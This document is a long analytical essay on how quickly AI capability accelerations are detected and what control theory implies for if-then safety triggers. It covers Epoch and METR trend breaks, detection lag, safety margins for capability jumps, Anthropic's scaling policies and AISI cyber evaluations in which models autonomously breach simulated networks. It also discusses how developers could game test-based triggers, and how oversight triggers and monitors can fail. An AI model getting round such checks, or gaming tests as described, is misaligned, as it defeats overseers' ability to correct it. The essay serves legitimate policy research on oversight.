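Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It reported in its newsletter that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 points a year in the two years before. The data include a model released on 17 December 2025, so the announcement came at least 20 months after the estimated change. In the same analysis, Epoch AI dated a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, at least 14 months before the announcement.

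Twenty months is close to the 19 from Lorden's formula, but the match is partly luck. Nobody was running a monthly detector on the index, and Epoch AI had to extend its data back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline. It warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR said in March 2025 that the pace might have risen, so a careful observer could suspect a change much earlier than anyone could establish it.

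The date of the change is also uncertain. A different analysis by Epoch AI starts the faster trend in September 2024, with the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the speed-up, but no company had released one by April, five months earlier. Epoch AI's original method looked for a single breakpoint, and the group has acknowledged that real accelerations may be more gradual. CUSUM also assumes a sudden change.

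Two years after the estimated break, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) returned to the question with more data. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, testing how well each curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests), progress had clearly sped up. A pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

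The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions, but notes that a year of data from before reasoning models may be too little to reveal a change in the trend. It adds that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and reward the model during training. A rule for biological weapons therefore couldn't safely assume the same acceleration.

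An industry-wide index can also hide when individual companies speed up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with posts into late 2026), split the index by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which took the lead and so set the trend for the whole frontier. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to get the same gains from reasoning training. METR instead considers AI speeding up the research itself the likely main cause of Anthropic's faster pace, which in Mowshowitz's summary is about 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate. Detecting a change in pace does not reveal its cause, which affects how long the new pace is likely to last.

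### Three months of data

In spring 2026 many people in the industry thought another acceleration was beginning. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell".

On Anthropic's version of the capability index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's index, the model was roughly on trend. Todd gave four possible explanations for the apparent jump: a fluke, an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating, general skills that make long tasks much easier to learn, and AI that was already speeding up research. He thought the first two most plausible but didn't rule out the other two.

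The CUSUM example shows why this caution was reasonable. If the old doubling time was seven months and the noise was as large as assumed above, six months' worth of progress in two months would add about 1.5 to the running total. That is just enough to trigger the detector set to allow one false alarm every two years, but well short of the 2.7 needed for the one set to allow one every ten years. Even if the pace really had doubled, three typical months of data would favour the new pace over the old by only about two to one.

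Todd also looked at revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even if neither company had sped up. A trigger based on total revenue would have to allow for this shift.

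Todd named several signs to watch over the next three months, starting with the length of task that Mythos Preview could complete 80 percent of the time in METR's tests. When METR added an early version of the model to its page on 8 May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Todd had estimated the model's 50 percent horizon at about 40 hours, longer than any task in the set. METR's tasks could therefore no longer provide the most useful new measurement precisely.

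### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a different kind of measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns by predicting text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.) OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it would in five years at the old rate.

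METR reported the break about nine months after its estimated date, but little of that delay came from the statistical method. OpenAI had the numbers throughout, and METR needed only two days once it had them. Disclosure rules would have shortened the lag more than any improvement in the method.

The size of the change depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. It reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, perhaps because it had already been falling while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

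*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how flat the perplexity curve was, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI says the sample was small.

The slow years before 2026 also suggest a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) points to public reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If OpenAI was catching up, its models' loss should fall more slowly once it has caught up. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but argues that METR should have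 treated it as the default. The few models since February can't show whether it is right, because a catch-up and a lasting acceleration look alike until the catch-up ends.

The loss data and the capability indexes also don't match on when progress sped up. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Techkoll quotes him as saying that this stage brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

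A trigger based on OpenAI's loss alone would therefore have missed the speed-up of 2024, and one based on the capability indexes alone would not yet have caught the change of 2026. A rule could fire on either measure, but it would raise more false alarms. Two detectors that each raise one false alarm in ten years would together raise one about every five years, if their errors were independent. Raising the alarm level on both to restore the ten-year rate would add about two and a half months to each one's delay in the worked example. That delay is small compared with missing an acceleration for a year or more because the rule didn't track the measure in which it appeared.

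## What control theory says about acting on delayed measurements

Late information does less harm when people can still correct things afterwards. Control theory, the branch of engineering that uses measurements to steer systems, gives limits on how late a correction can come when what is being corrected keeps growing.

The standard classroom example of feedback is balancing a broomstick upright on an open palm by watching the stick and moving the hand under it when it starts to lean. In a feedback loop, someone observes a system, compares it with what they intended and steps in when the two differ. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the idea to frontier AI and adds that the information has to arrive soon enough for the intervention to change the outcome.

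A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it falls faster. Åström (2020) calculates in *Feedback Fundamentals* that a person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond can balance a stick reliably only if it is longer than about half a metre. A camera-guided machine with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance one of 4 centimetres. The difficulty depends on the lag relative to the speed of the fall or, in AI policy, relative to the doubling time.

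### How much delay a correction can tolerate

The simplest version of the problem is one equation:

x′(t) = a·x(t) − K·x(t−τ)

Here x is the quantity to be kept near zero, such as the lean of the stick, and x′(t) is its rate of change at time t. Without correction, x grows at rate a, which equals ln 2/d, or about 0.693/d, for a doubling time d. The last term is the correction, which has strength K and depends on x(t−τ), the value of x one total lag ago. For AI, x could stand for the amount by which capability exceeds what existing safeguards can handle, and K for how strongly developers or regulators act to reduce it.

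Without a lag, x changes at the rate (a − K)·x, so any K larger than a makes it shrink. With a lag, x keeps growing before the correction takes effect, so a correction sized for the old reading is too small. A larger K makes up for this, but once x starts to fall, the correction is still based on earlier, higher readings and pushes x past zero. If K is too large, each swing is bigger than the last.

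The border between swings that die out and swings that grow is a steady oscillation, x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast x swings. Putting this into the equation gives a = K·cos(ωτ) and ω = K·sin(ωτ). Dividing the sine condition by the cosine condition gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a, which rearranges to:

aτ = ωτ / tan(ωτ)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is always larger than the angle itself in radians, so the right-hand side is always below 1. The swings therefore start to grow at some lag shorter than 1/a, whatever K is. The longest tolerable lag is closest to 1/a when K is only slightly larger than a.

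Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove this in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*. They remark that engineers already knew that a long enough delay could make any given correction fail, but that nobody had explicitly stated that one fixed delay makes every correction fail.

If capability has a doubling time of d, then 1/a is d/0.693, or about 1.44d. With a doubling time of seven months, the lag has to be under about ten months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months (about 105 days), it has to be under about five months. The worked example has a five-month doubling time, which gives a limit of 7.2 months, so its ten-month total lag is too long for any K. A developer that cut the lag to five months by doing most of the security work early would be within the limit.

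A lag just under the limit still leaves little room for error. At half the maximum lag, any K between 1 and 2.5 times a will work. At nine-tenths of the maximum, K has to be between 1 and 1.17 times a, so policymakers would need to know the effect of their policy to within about 17 percent.

Governments rarely know that. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, asked whether authorities could control the epidemic by adjusting restrictions in response to daily test reports. The reports lagged infections by 9 to 12 days, while cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days shortly before the lockdowns. One estimate of how much a lockdown reduced transmission had a confidence interval from 10 to 80 percent. To allow for such uncertainty, Casella required aτ to be below 0.156, a lag of less than about a quarter of a doubling time. With a five-month doubling time, the limit is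 1.1 months.

Åström's rule for the stick is looser. It requires aτ below 0.33, which would allow a delay of 2.4 months. Casella also points out that no theorem extends the limits of a linear controller to every feedback policy, and treats 0.156 as a benchmark. In another epidemic model, from *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022), control also becomes unstable when the feedback delay is too long relative to the time people stay infectious.

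### Correcting on the rate of change

If the value was rising fast at the last reading, it is probably well above that reading now. A rule can allow for this by responding to the measured rate of change as well as the level, which adds the term −L·x′(t−τ) to the equation. The same steps then give a longest tolerable lag of (1 + L)/a.

L has to stay below 1. Otherwise a sudden change in the growth rate causes an opposite change at least as large one lag later, which causes another, and the swings never die out. *Analysis and Design of Strongly Stabilizing PID Controllers for Time-Delay Systems* (2020) proves that too strong a response to the rate of change makes the system unstable under any delay, however short. This method can therefore at best approach aτ = 2, a lag of 2.9 doubling times. At a five-month doubling time, the limit rises from 7.2 months to 14.4, enough to cover the ten-month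 lag.

The extra room for delay is easy to lose because a growth rate is harder to measure than a level. A 12-month average adds 5.5 months of lag, which brings a ten-month lag to 15.5 months, over the limit again.

Engineers also have to smooth their measurements of change, and smoothing doesn't always shorten the delay a system can tolerate. In an example from *A numerical approach to the co-design of PID controllers and low-pass filters* (2026), heavier smoothing lengthened it. The response to the rate of change in that example was so strong that any delay would have made the system unstable without smoothing. A moderate response to a moderately smoothed trend is therefore safer than a strong response to the latest month's change.

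Most industrial controllers also respond to the sum of past errors, which helps remove small, persistent errors. According to *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023), for an unstable system of this simple kind, responding to the rate of change doubles how far the timing of the correction can slip, measured as a fraction of a cycle, and adding the sum of past errors doesn't increase that limit further.

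### Acting on a predicted state

A controller can also respond to a calculation of where x will be when the correction takes effect. The method goes back to the Smith predictor of the late 1950s, which was for systems that settle down by themselves. Engineers later extended it to unstable ones, a history that *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026) recounts. If u(s) is the correction ordered at time s, and the whole lag falls between ordering a correction and its effect, the prediction is:

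x(t+τ) = e^(aτ)·x(t) − ∫ e^(a(t−s))·u(s) ds, with the integral running from t − τ to t.

The e^(aτ) term projects the latest reading forward at its growth rate, and the integral subtracts the effect of corrections already in progress. Suppose the reading is 1, the lag is ten months and the doubling time is five months. With no corrections in progress, x will reach 4 by the end of the lag. If earlier corrections will take off 1.5 by then, the controller should respond to 2.5. Without the integral, it would respond to 4 and correct for the same 1.5 twice.

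The correction then takes effect when x has the value the controller used to calculate it, so x changes at the rate (a − K)·x, as it would without lag. In theory, this works for a lag of any length.

A predictor doesn't remove the lag, however. *Reduced-order Smith predictor for state feedback control with guaranteed stability* (2025) describes the resulting system as behaving like one with no delay, except that its response is shifted later by the length of the delay. An unexpected disturbance that occurs after the prediction is calculated still goes uncorrected until the lag has passed.

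Predictor control is the engineering counterpart of a forecast-triggered rule, but it recalculates the forecast with every new reading. A plan that policymakers never update has no feedback, and any error in its starting point grows at rate a. At a five-month doubling time, an error of 1 becomes 16 in 20 months. Casella gives this as the reason a government can't simply follow a schedule of partial restrictions written in advance. Control theory therefore supports forecast triggers if people keep checking the forecasts against measurements.

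The prediction also requires an accurate growth rate. With a ten-month lag, a developer that expects a five-month doubling time when the real one is 3.5 months would base its correction on a value too low by a factor of about 1.8.

It also needs the right lag. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites an earlier result about controllers that have to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. The result shows that, for a system with one growth rate a, no linear controller with fixed settings can do this if the maximum exceeds 2/a. Not knowing the lag therefore brings back the limit of 2.9 doubling times. This is a serious problem for AI because evaluators can't yet infer their own detection lags from published results.

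### Errors grow along with the lag

The factor e^(aτ) in the prediction also multiplies any error in the reading. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that the worst-case amplification of measurement errors is at least e^(aτ) for any linear controller that keeps the system stable.

Their proof starts from the fact that a controller that stabilises x must pass on, at full size, a signal that grows at rate a. The lag shrinks this signal by a factor of e^(aτ), because the signal was smaller by that factor one lag ago. The rest of the loop must therefore enlarge it by e^(aτ). A standard theorem then implies that, at some frequency, the loop amplifies a steady, repeating error by at least e^(aτ).

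Åström gives the same bound, which is 2.7 at aτ = 1 and 7.4 at aτ = 2. The bound, e^(aτ), equals 2^(τ/d), the factor by which x grows during the lag. In the worked example it is 4, so an error of 5 units in the test results that repeats at the worst frequency would push x off course by at least 20 units.

Errors at other frequencies may do much less damage. But no design can do better than 4, and most do worse. With the simple correction on x alone, the amplification grows without limit as the lag approaches the point where the swings stop dying out.

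| Doubling time | Longest lag, correcting on the level | Longest lag, correcting on the level and rate of change | Longest lag by Casella's benchmark | Least worst-case error amplification with a ten-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10.1 months | 20.2 months | 1.6 months | 2.7 |
| 5 months | 7.2 months | 14.4 months | 1.1 months | 4 |
| 3.5 months | 5.0 months | 10.1 months | 0.8 months | 7.2 |

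Designers can overlook this kind of limit. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture to control engineers, describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, any deviation of its nose from level flight would grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Several design teams used software to search for a controller that met the military's safety margins.

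None of the teams succeeded, and they realised only late in the process that the sampling rate of the computers and the flexing of the airframe ruled it out. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein reached the same conclusion with a short calculation that didn't require designing a controller. For AI policy, the equivalent calculation is 2^(τ/d). If the result is unacceptable, redrafting the trigger won't help, and policymakers would have to shorten the lag or slow the growth.

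### When the power to act is limited

The analysis so far put no limit on the correction, but in practice the correction has some maximum, U. Growth adds a·x, so once x is larger than U/a, x keeps growing even under the strongest correction available. Stein lists it as a basic fact of the field that a controller with limited power can bring an unstable system back only from small enough departures.

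The correction has to start working before x reaches U/a, and x grows by a factor of 2^(τ/d) during the lag. The trigger therefore has to be at or below:

(U/a)·2^(−τ/d)

Suppose that hackers use an AI tool to break into a company's computers, that the number of infected machines doubles every five months if nobody intervenes, and that the staff can clean at most ten a month. At 72 infected machines, growth adds ten a month and the staff can only keep up. If the total lag is ten months, or two doublings, they have to set the trigger at a quarter of that level, or 18 machines. If the doubling time halves, growth reaches ten a month at 36 machines instead of 72, and the ten-month lag covers four doublings. The trigger then falls to about two machines, an eighth of its earlier level.

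Even that assumes the staff can use all their power against the growth. Havre and Skogestad, in *Performance limitations for unstable SISO plants*, calculate how large a correction has to be to cope with outside disturbances and measurement noise. Disturbances and noise each use up part of U, so a realistic trigger would have to be lower still.

How fast the correction can change also matters. Saab's Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 during one of its first test flights. According to press reports that Stein cites, the control software became unstable when it commanded faster movements than the control surfaces could make, and the hardware hadn't failed. A security team that can hire only a few people a month has the same kind of limit, however large its eventual budget.

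By Casella's figures, a real trigger may have to be set far below capacity. In Italy, the number of active Covid-19 cases peaked at eight times its level on the day of the lockdown, and in France at ten times. About 4 percent of active cases in Italy needed intensive care, so 1,000 intensive-care beds would be enough for 25,000 active cases. To stay within that limit, the government would have had to lock down when there were about 3,100 active cases.

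The nine-day reporting delay explains only part of the eightfold rise, a factor of 3.3 at a doubling time of 5.2 days. Most of the rest came from people staying ill for about a month, so cases kept accumulating even after new infections had started to fall. A similar problem arises with AI, since a stolen copy of a model's weights remains usable after the developer improves its security.

### How well the comparison fits AI

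The limits of 1 and 2 on aτ apply when people keep adjusting a correction as readings come in. Most AI triggers fire once and switch on a protection. Casella calls the epidemic version of this suppression: authorities wait for a set number of cases, impose restrictions strong enough to make the epidemic shrink, and keep them in place. Swings can't build up because nobody is adjusting the restrictions, so suppression can succeed with a lag far too long for fine-tuning. The epidemic still grows by a factor of 2^(τ/d) during the lag, which is why Casella wants the restrictions early. An if-then commitment that halts development resembles suppression, but the limits on aτ apply to a regulator that tightens and loosens requirements after each new model.

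The equation also assumes that a correction removes an amount set by the old reading, whereas a rule that slows AI development would reduce the growth rate. Suppose the rule lowers the growth rate by K for every factor of e (about 2.7) by which the last reading exceeds some chosen level. Such a rule can be stable at any lag τ, provided K is small enough that Kτ is below π/2.

Delay now causes an overshoot instead of imposing a hard limit. Growth stops only when capability reaches e^(a/K) times the chosen level. Because the lag limits how large K can be, that multiple is at least e^(0.64aτ). In the worked example the minimum is 2.4, and getting close to it takes a K so large that the swings barely die out. A K small enough to avoid swings altogether, with Kτ at 1/e, lets capability settle at 43 times the chosen level. Delay is therefore less of an obstacle to slowing growth than the original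 equation implies, but the minimum overshoot still rises exponentially with the number of doublings in the lag.

Many AI rules strengthen safeguards without changing capability growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats AI capabilities and society's capacity to control them as separate quantities that change at their own rates, and adds that a widening gap between them doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate. When a rule acts only on safeguards, the correction doesn't feed back into x, so delay can't cause instability.

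If developers build each round of safeguards for the capability they last measured, the safeguards always trail actual capability by a factor of 2^(τ/d), or 4 in the worked example, no matter how often the developers update them. To close the gap, they would have to build for the capability they expect at the end of the lag. If they assumed a seven-month doubling time when the real one was five, they would build for 2.7 times the measured level instead of 4. That would still be closer than not forecasting.

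Real doubling times also change, so a single d is only an approximation. Recalculating 2^(τ/d) with each new estimate of d accounts for gradual changes but not for a jump during the lag.

Companies, unlike the stick, can also anticipate attempts to control them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated companies learn and reorganise, often in ways that move a risk somewhere else. A company that expects a trigger to fire at a certain test score might rush a release out before the test, which speeds up growth, or train its model less on the tested skill, which distorts the reading. It might also start its security work early, which would shorten the lag.

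*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations of how such reactions interact with delay. Each population consisted of 240 simple programs, and an institution responded to their behaviour after a lag. Populations with fixed behaviour stayed stable however sharply the institution responded, but those that adapted to the response became unstable when the delay was long enough. With a more gradual response, instability began only at longer delays. Agents that learned from rewards were less prone to runaway behaviour than agents that only reacted, so adaptation isn't always harmful.

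These programs are very different from AI companies, and the simulations can't be used to estimate how much delay a real regulator could tolerate. But consistent with the general theory, adding a regulator that received the same outdated signal as the institution appeared to turn runaway behaviour into limited swings without making the population stable. By the same logic, a second AI regulator that reads the same quarterly reports as the first would help less than one that can test a model while the company is still using it internally.

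## Sudden capability jumps and the size of the safety margin

A rule can make up for its lag by triggering before any model reaches the capability threshold. The safety margin has to cover the growth that rule-makers expect during the lag, plus any jump in that time.

Suppose a rule fires when the best model is m doublings below the threshold. Steady growth adds τ/d doublings over the total lag. Let J be the largest jump that the rule-makers want to cover, counted in doublings beyond the trend. By the time the protection works, the best model could have gained τ/d + J doublings, so it is still at or below the threshold only if:

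m ≥ τ/d + J

With a total lag of nine months and a doubling time of seven months, growth alone uses up about 1.3 doublings of the safety margin, a factor of 2.4. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it uses up about 2.6 doublings, a factor of 5.9. On top of this, each doubling of J halves the level at which the rule has to trigger.

| Doubling time | Trigger level, no jump covered | Trigger level, J = 1 | Trigger level, J = 2 |
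|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 41% of the threshold | 21% | 10% |
| 3.5 months | 17% | 8% | 4% |

J has to cover every departure from the trend during the lag. At the pace at which Anthropic released models in early 2026, a nine-month lag would include three or four releases, and their jumps add up. An unnoticed change of pace also uses up the margin. If rule-makers assume a seven-month doubling time and the real one is 3.5 months, capability doubles 1.3 more times during the lag than they planned for, which uses as much of the margin as a jump of that size.

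### When a jump is larger than the margin

With a seven-month doubling time, a margin of 2.3 doublings covers the nine-month lag and a jump of one doubling. Suppose the best model is just under the trigger level when the next one arrives. If the new model is one doubling above trend, the protection starts working just as models reach the threshold. If it is 1.5 doublings above trend, the protection comes 3.5 months late. If it is 2.3 or more doublings above trend, it has already reached the threshold when it sets off the trigger, and the protection comes nine months late.

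Every rule triggered by a warning at a lower level fails when a jump is that large. Adding more warning levels doesn't help, because the jump skips them too. Faster testing helps only in part, since the developer still needs the whole preparation time. The developer can withhold the new model while building the protection if it tests the model before anyone uses it. Otherwise the protection must already exist, so someone must have started building it based on a forecast that did more than extend the trend.

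A wider margin covers larger jumps, but it makes the rule fire too early when no jump comes. The protection is ready J × d months before models reach the threshold, which is seven months for one doubling at the slower pace and 14 for two. If the period that matters is the next year, a rule with J = 1 raises a false alarm whenever progress stays on trend, because it fires 16 months before models reach the threshold. Suppose one release in twenty brings a jump of the size covered, and three releases fall within the lag. The chance of at least one such jump is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent, so the extra margin goes unused about six times in seven.

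A low trigger level also applies to more companies. With J = 2, the rule fires 23 months before the trend reaches the threshold. By the time the leading developer reaches the threshold, every company less than 23 months behind will already have had to start work, including some that may never build a model that dangerous.

### Anthropic's buffers in effective compute

Anthropic's early policies measured the safety margin in effective compute. A model's effective compute grows by a factor of K when the model improves as much as it would have with K times the training computation. This measure includes gains from better algorithms, unlike the legal thresholds that count only raw computation.

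The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, left less room than it seems, because a model could grow between tests. Anthropic had to test at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a ninefold increase a year as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, a model that passed a test just under the trigger would grow about 1.7-fold before the next one three months later. The remaining factor of about 3.5 would leave nearly seven months to finish testing and put the protections in place. If a sudden gain brought almost the full fourfold increase between tests, the remaining factor would be about 6/4, or 1.5, leaving about 2.2 months. If the protections still weren't ready, Anthropic had promised to pause, as GovAI describes.

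Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. Anthropic had to run full tests once six months of better prompting, fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no measure of their effect. Testing and the decision were supposed to take about a month.

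The size of the margin was now largely a matter of judgement. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. If Anthropic couldn't rule the danger out, it would add the safeguards anyway. It explicitly accepted false alarms, acknowledging in a footnote that it might add safeguards long before any model was demonstrably close.

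In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. These are deadlines for publishing, and Anthropic can test more often. But a calendar deadline doesn't adjust to the pace of progress as a compute interval does. At ninefold growth a year, six months brings a threefold gain. At 81-fold, which Anthropic gives as an example of doubled progress, six months brings a ninefold gain, while the time between tests set at every fourfold increase would shorten from 7.6 months to 3.8.

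### Jumps in past technologies

How much of J to include in the safety margin depends on how often jumps happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 technological trends examined by the research group AI Impacts. Ten events clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear to conclude much from them.

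These numbers can't serve as a base rate. AI Impacts (2019) warns that its sample is probably heavily skewed towards jumps, because it was looking for them. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that about four, possibly fewer, would survive a closer look.

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is also far too coarse for AI. Ten years at a seven-month doubling time is 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000, and no safety margin could cover a jump that large. A margin can cover a jump of one or two doublings, but that is only 7 to 14 months of progress, so AI Impacts didn't count such jumps.

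The individual cases are more useful, because some of the jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, since none could fly that far. In 1919 one flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile must be extremely fast to travel that far at all, so Grace argues that anyone watching rocket speeds climb could have predicted the jump. For AI, this suggests tracking the missing abilities that still prevent a dangerous use, as well as the dangerous use itself.

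Nuclear weapons were harder to predict. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength. Newly discovered physics then made possible the first nuclear weapons, which were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, or 11 doublings beyond the best earlier explosives. Established theory was also an unreliable guide. Physicists thought it ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but within two years of a discovery in 1986 the record had reached about 125 kelvin.

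The size of a jump also depends on the trend curve it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepened towards a limit, which is how warship sizes had been growing.

### Jumps that come from the test

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, started the argument about jumps in AI. It described abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size on. If that pattern were general, tests of today's models would be a poor guide to what the next ones can do.

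Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method created most of these jumps. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

The effect is easy to reproduce with a cyberattack of 32 steps, the length of a simulated attack called The Last Ones that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. Suppose every step has to succeed, and the chance of failing a step halves with each new model, from 20 percent to 10, 5 and 2.5. The chance of completing the attack then goes from under 0.1 percent to 3, 19 and 44 percent. Testers who make ten attempts with each model would probably see none succeed, then none, then about two and about four. (Real models can retry failed steps, so this is only an illustration.)

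The jump is harmful even if the underlying curve is smooth, because companies suffer from completed attacks. But the smooth curve provides the warning. A rule that tracks the failure rate per step can have a safety margin, while a rule that tracks completed attacks may have none. AISI publishes the average number of steps each model completes.

Later work has left the dispute partly open. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities appeared only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning small models on a task could sometimes predict whether models with up to four times the training compute could do it. Anthropic used the same fourfold interval between tests, but Snell's team tried the method on standard language benchmarks, not on dangerous skills.

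### Jumps that only outsiders see

A company can also create an apparent jump by changing when it releases models. If it always holds them for six months, the public trend runs six months late. For a regulator who sees only released models, that delay is part of the detection lag, and at a 3.5-month doubling time it adds 1.7 doublings to the margin. If the company then releases one model immediately, outsiders see six months of extra progress at once, while the company's own testers see nothing unusual. Giving outside testers earlier access removes this kind of jump, whereas widening the margin only allows for it.

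### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Outsiders put the model roughly on trend, while Anthropic estimated that the pace had risen 1.9-fold if the break was at Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it was one model later, at Opus 4.6. If the model gained six months of progress in two, the extra four months would be about 0.85 doublings at a doubling time of 4.7 months, so a margin with J = 1 would have covered them.

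That doubling time comes from hacking tests. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cyber task that leading models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

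AISI also could not tell how far above the trend they were. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. When AISI removed the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The tests could therefore show that something unusual had happened, but could not give rule-makers a value for J.

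The change looks smaller on software tasks. AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. But this is weak evidence against a jump, because one model has little effect on a trend fitted to many. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and the model's system card placed it back on the old trend. This fits a one-off jump better than a lasting change, although nine days is too short a gap to settle the question.

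After its first report, AISI also received a later version of Mythos Preview, which scored higher and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the second of AISI's two simulated attacks at the time. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A rule that requires testing only when a company announces a new model would have missed that gain.

### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence for a jump in 2026 came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

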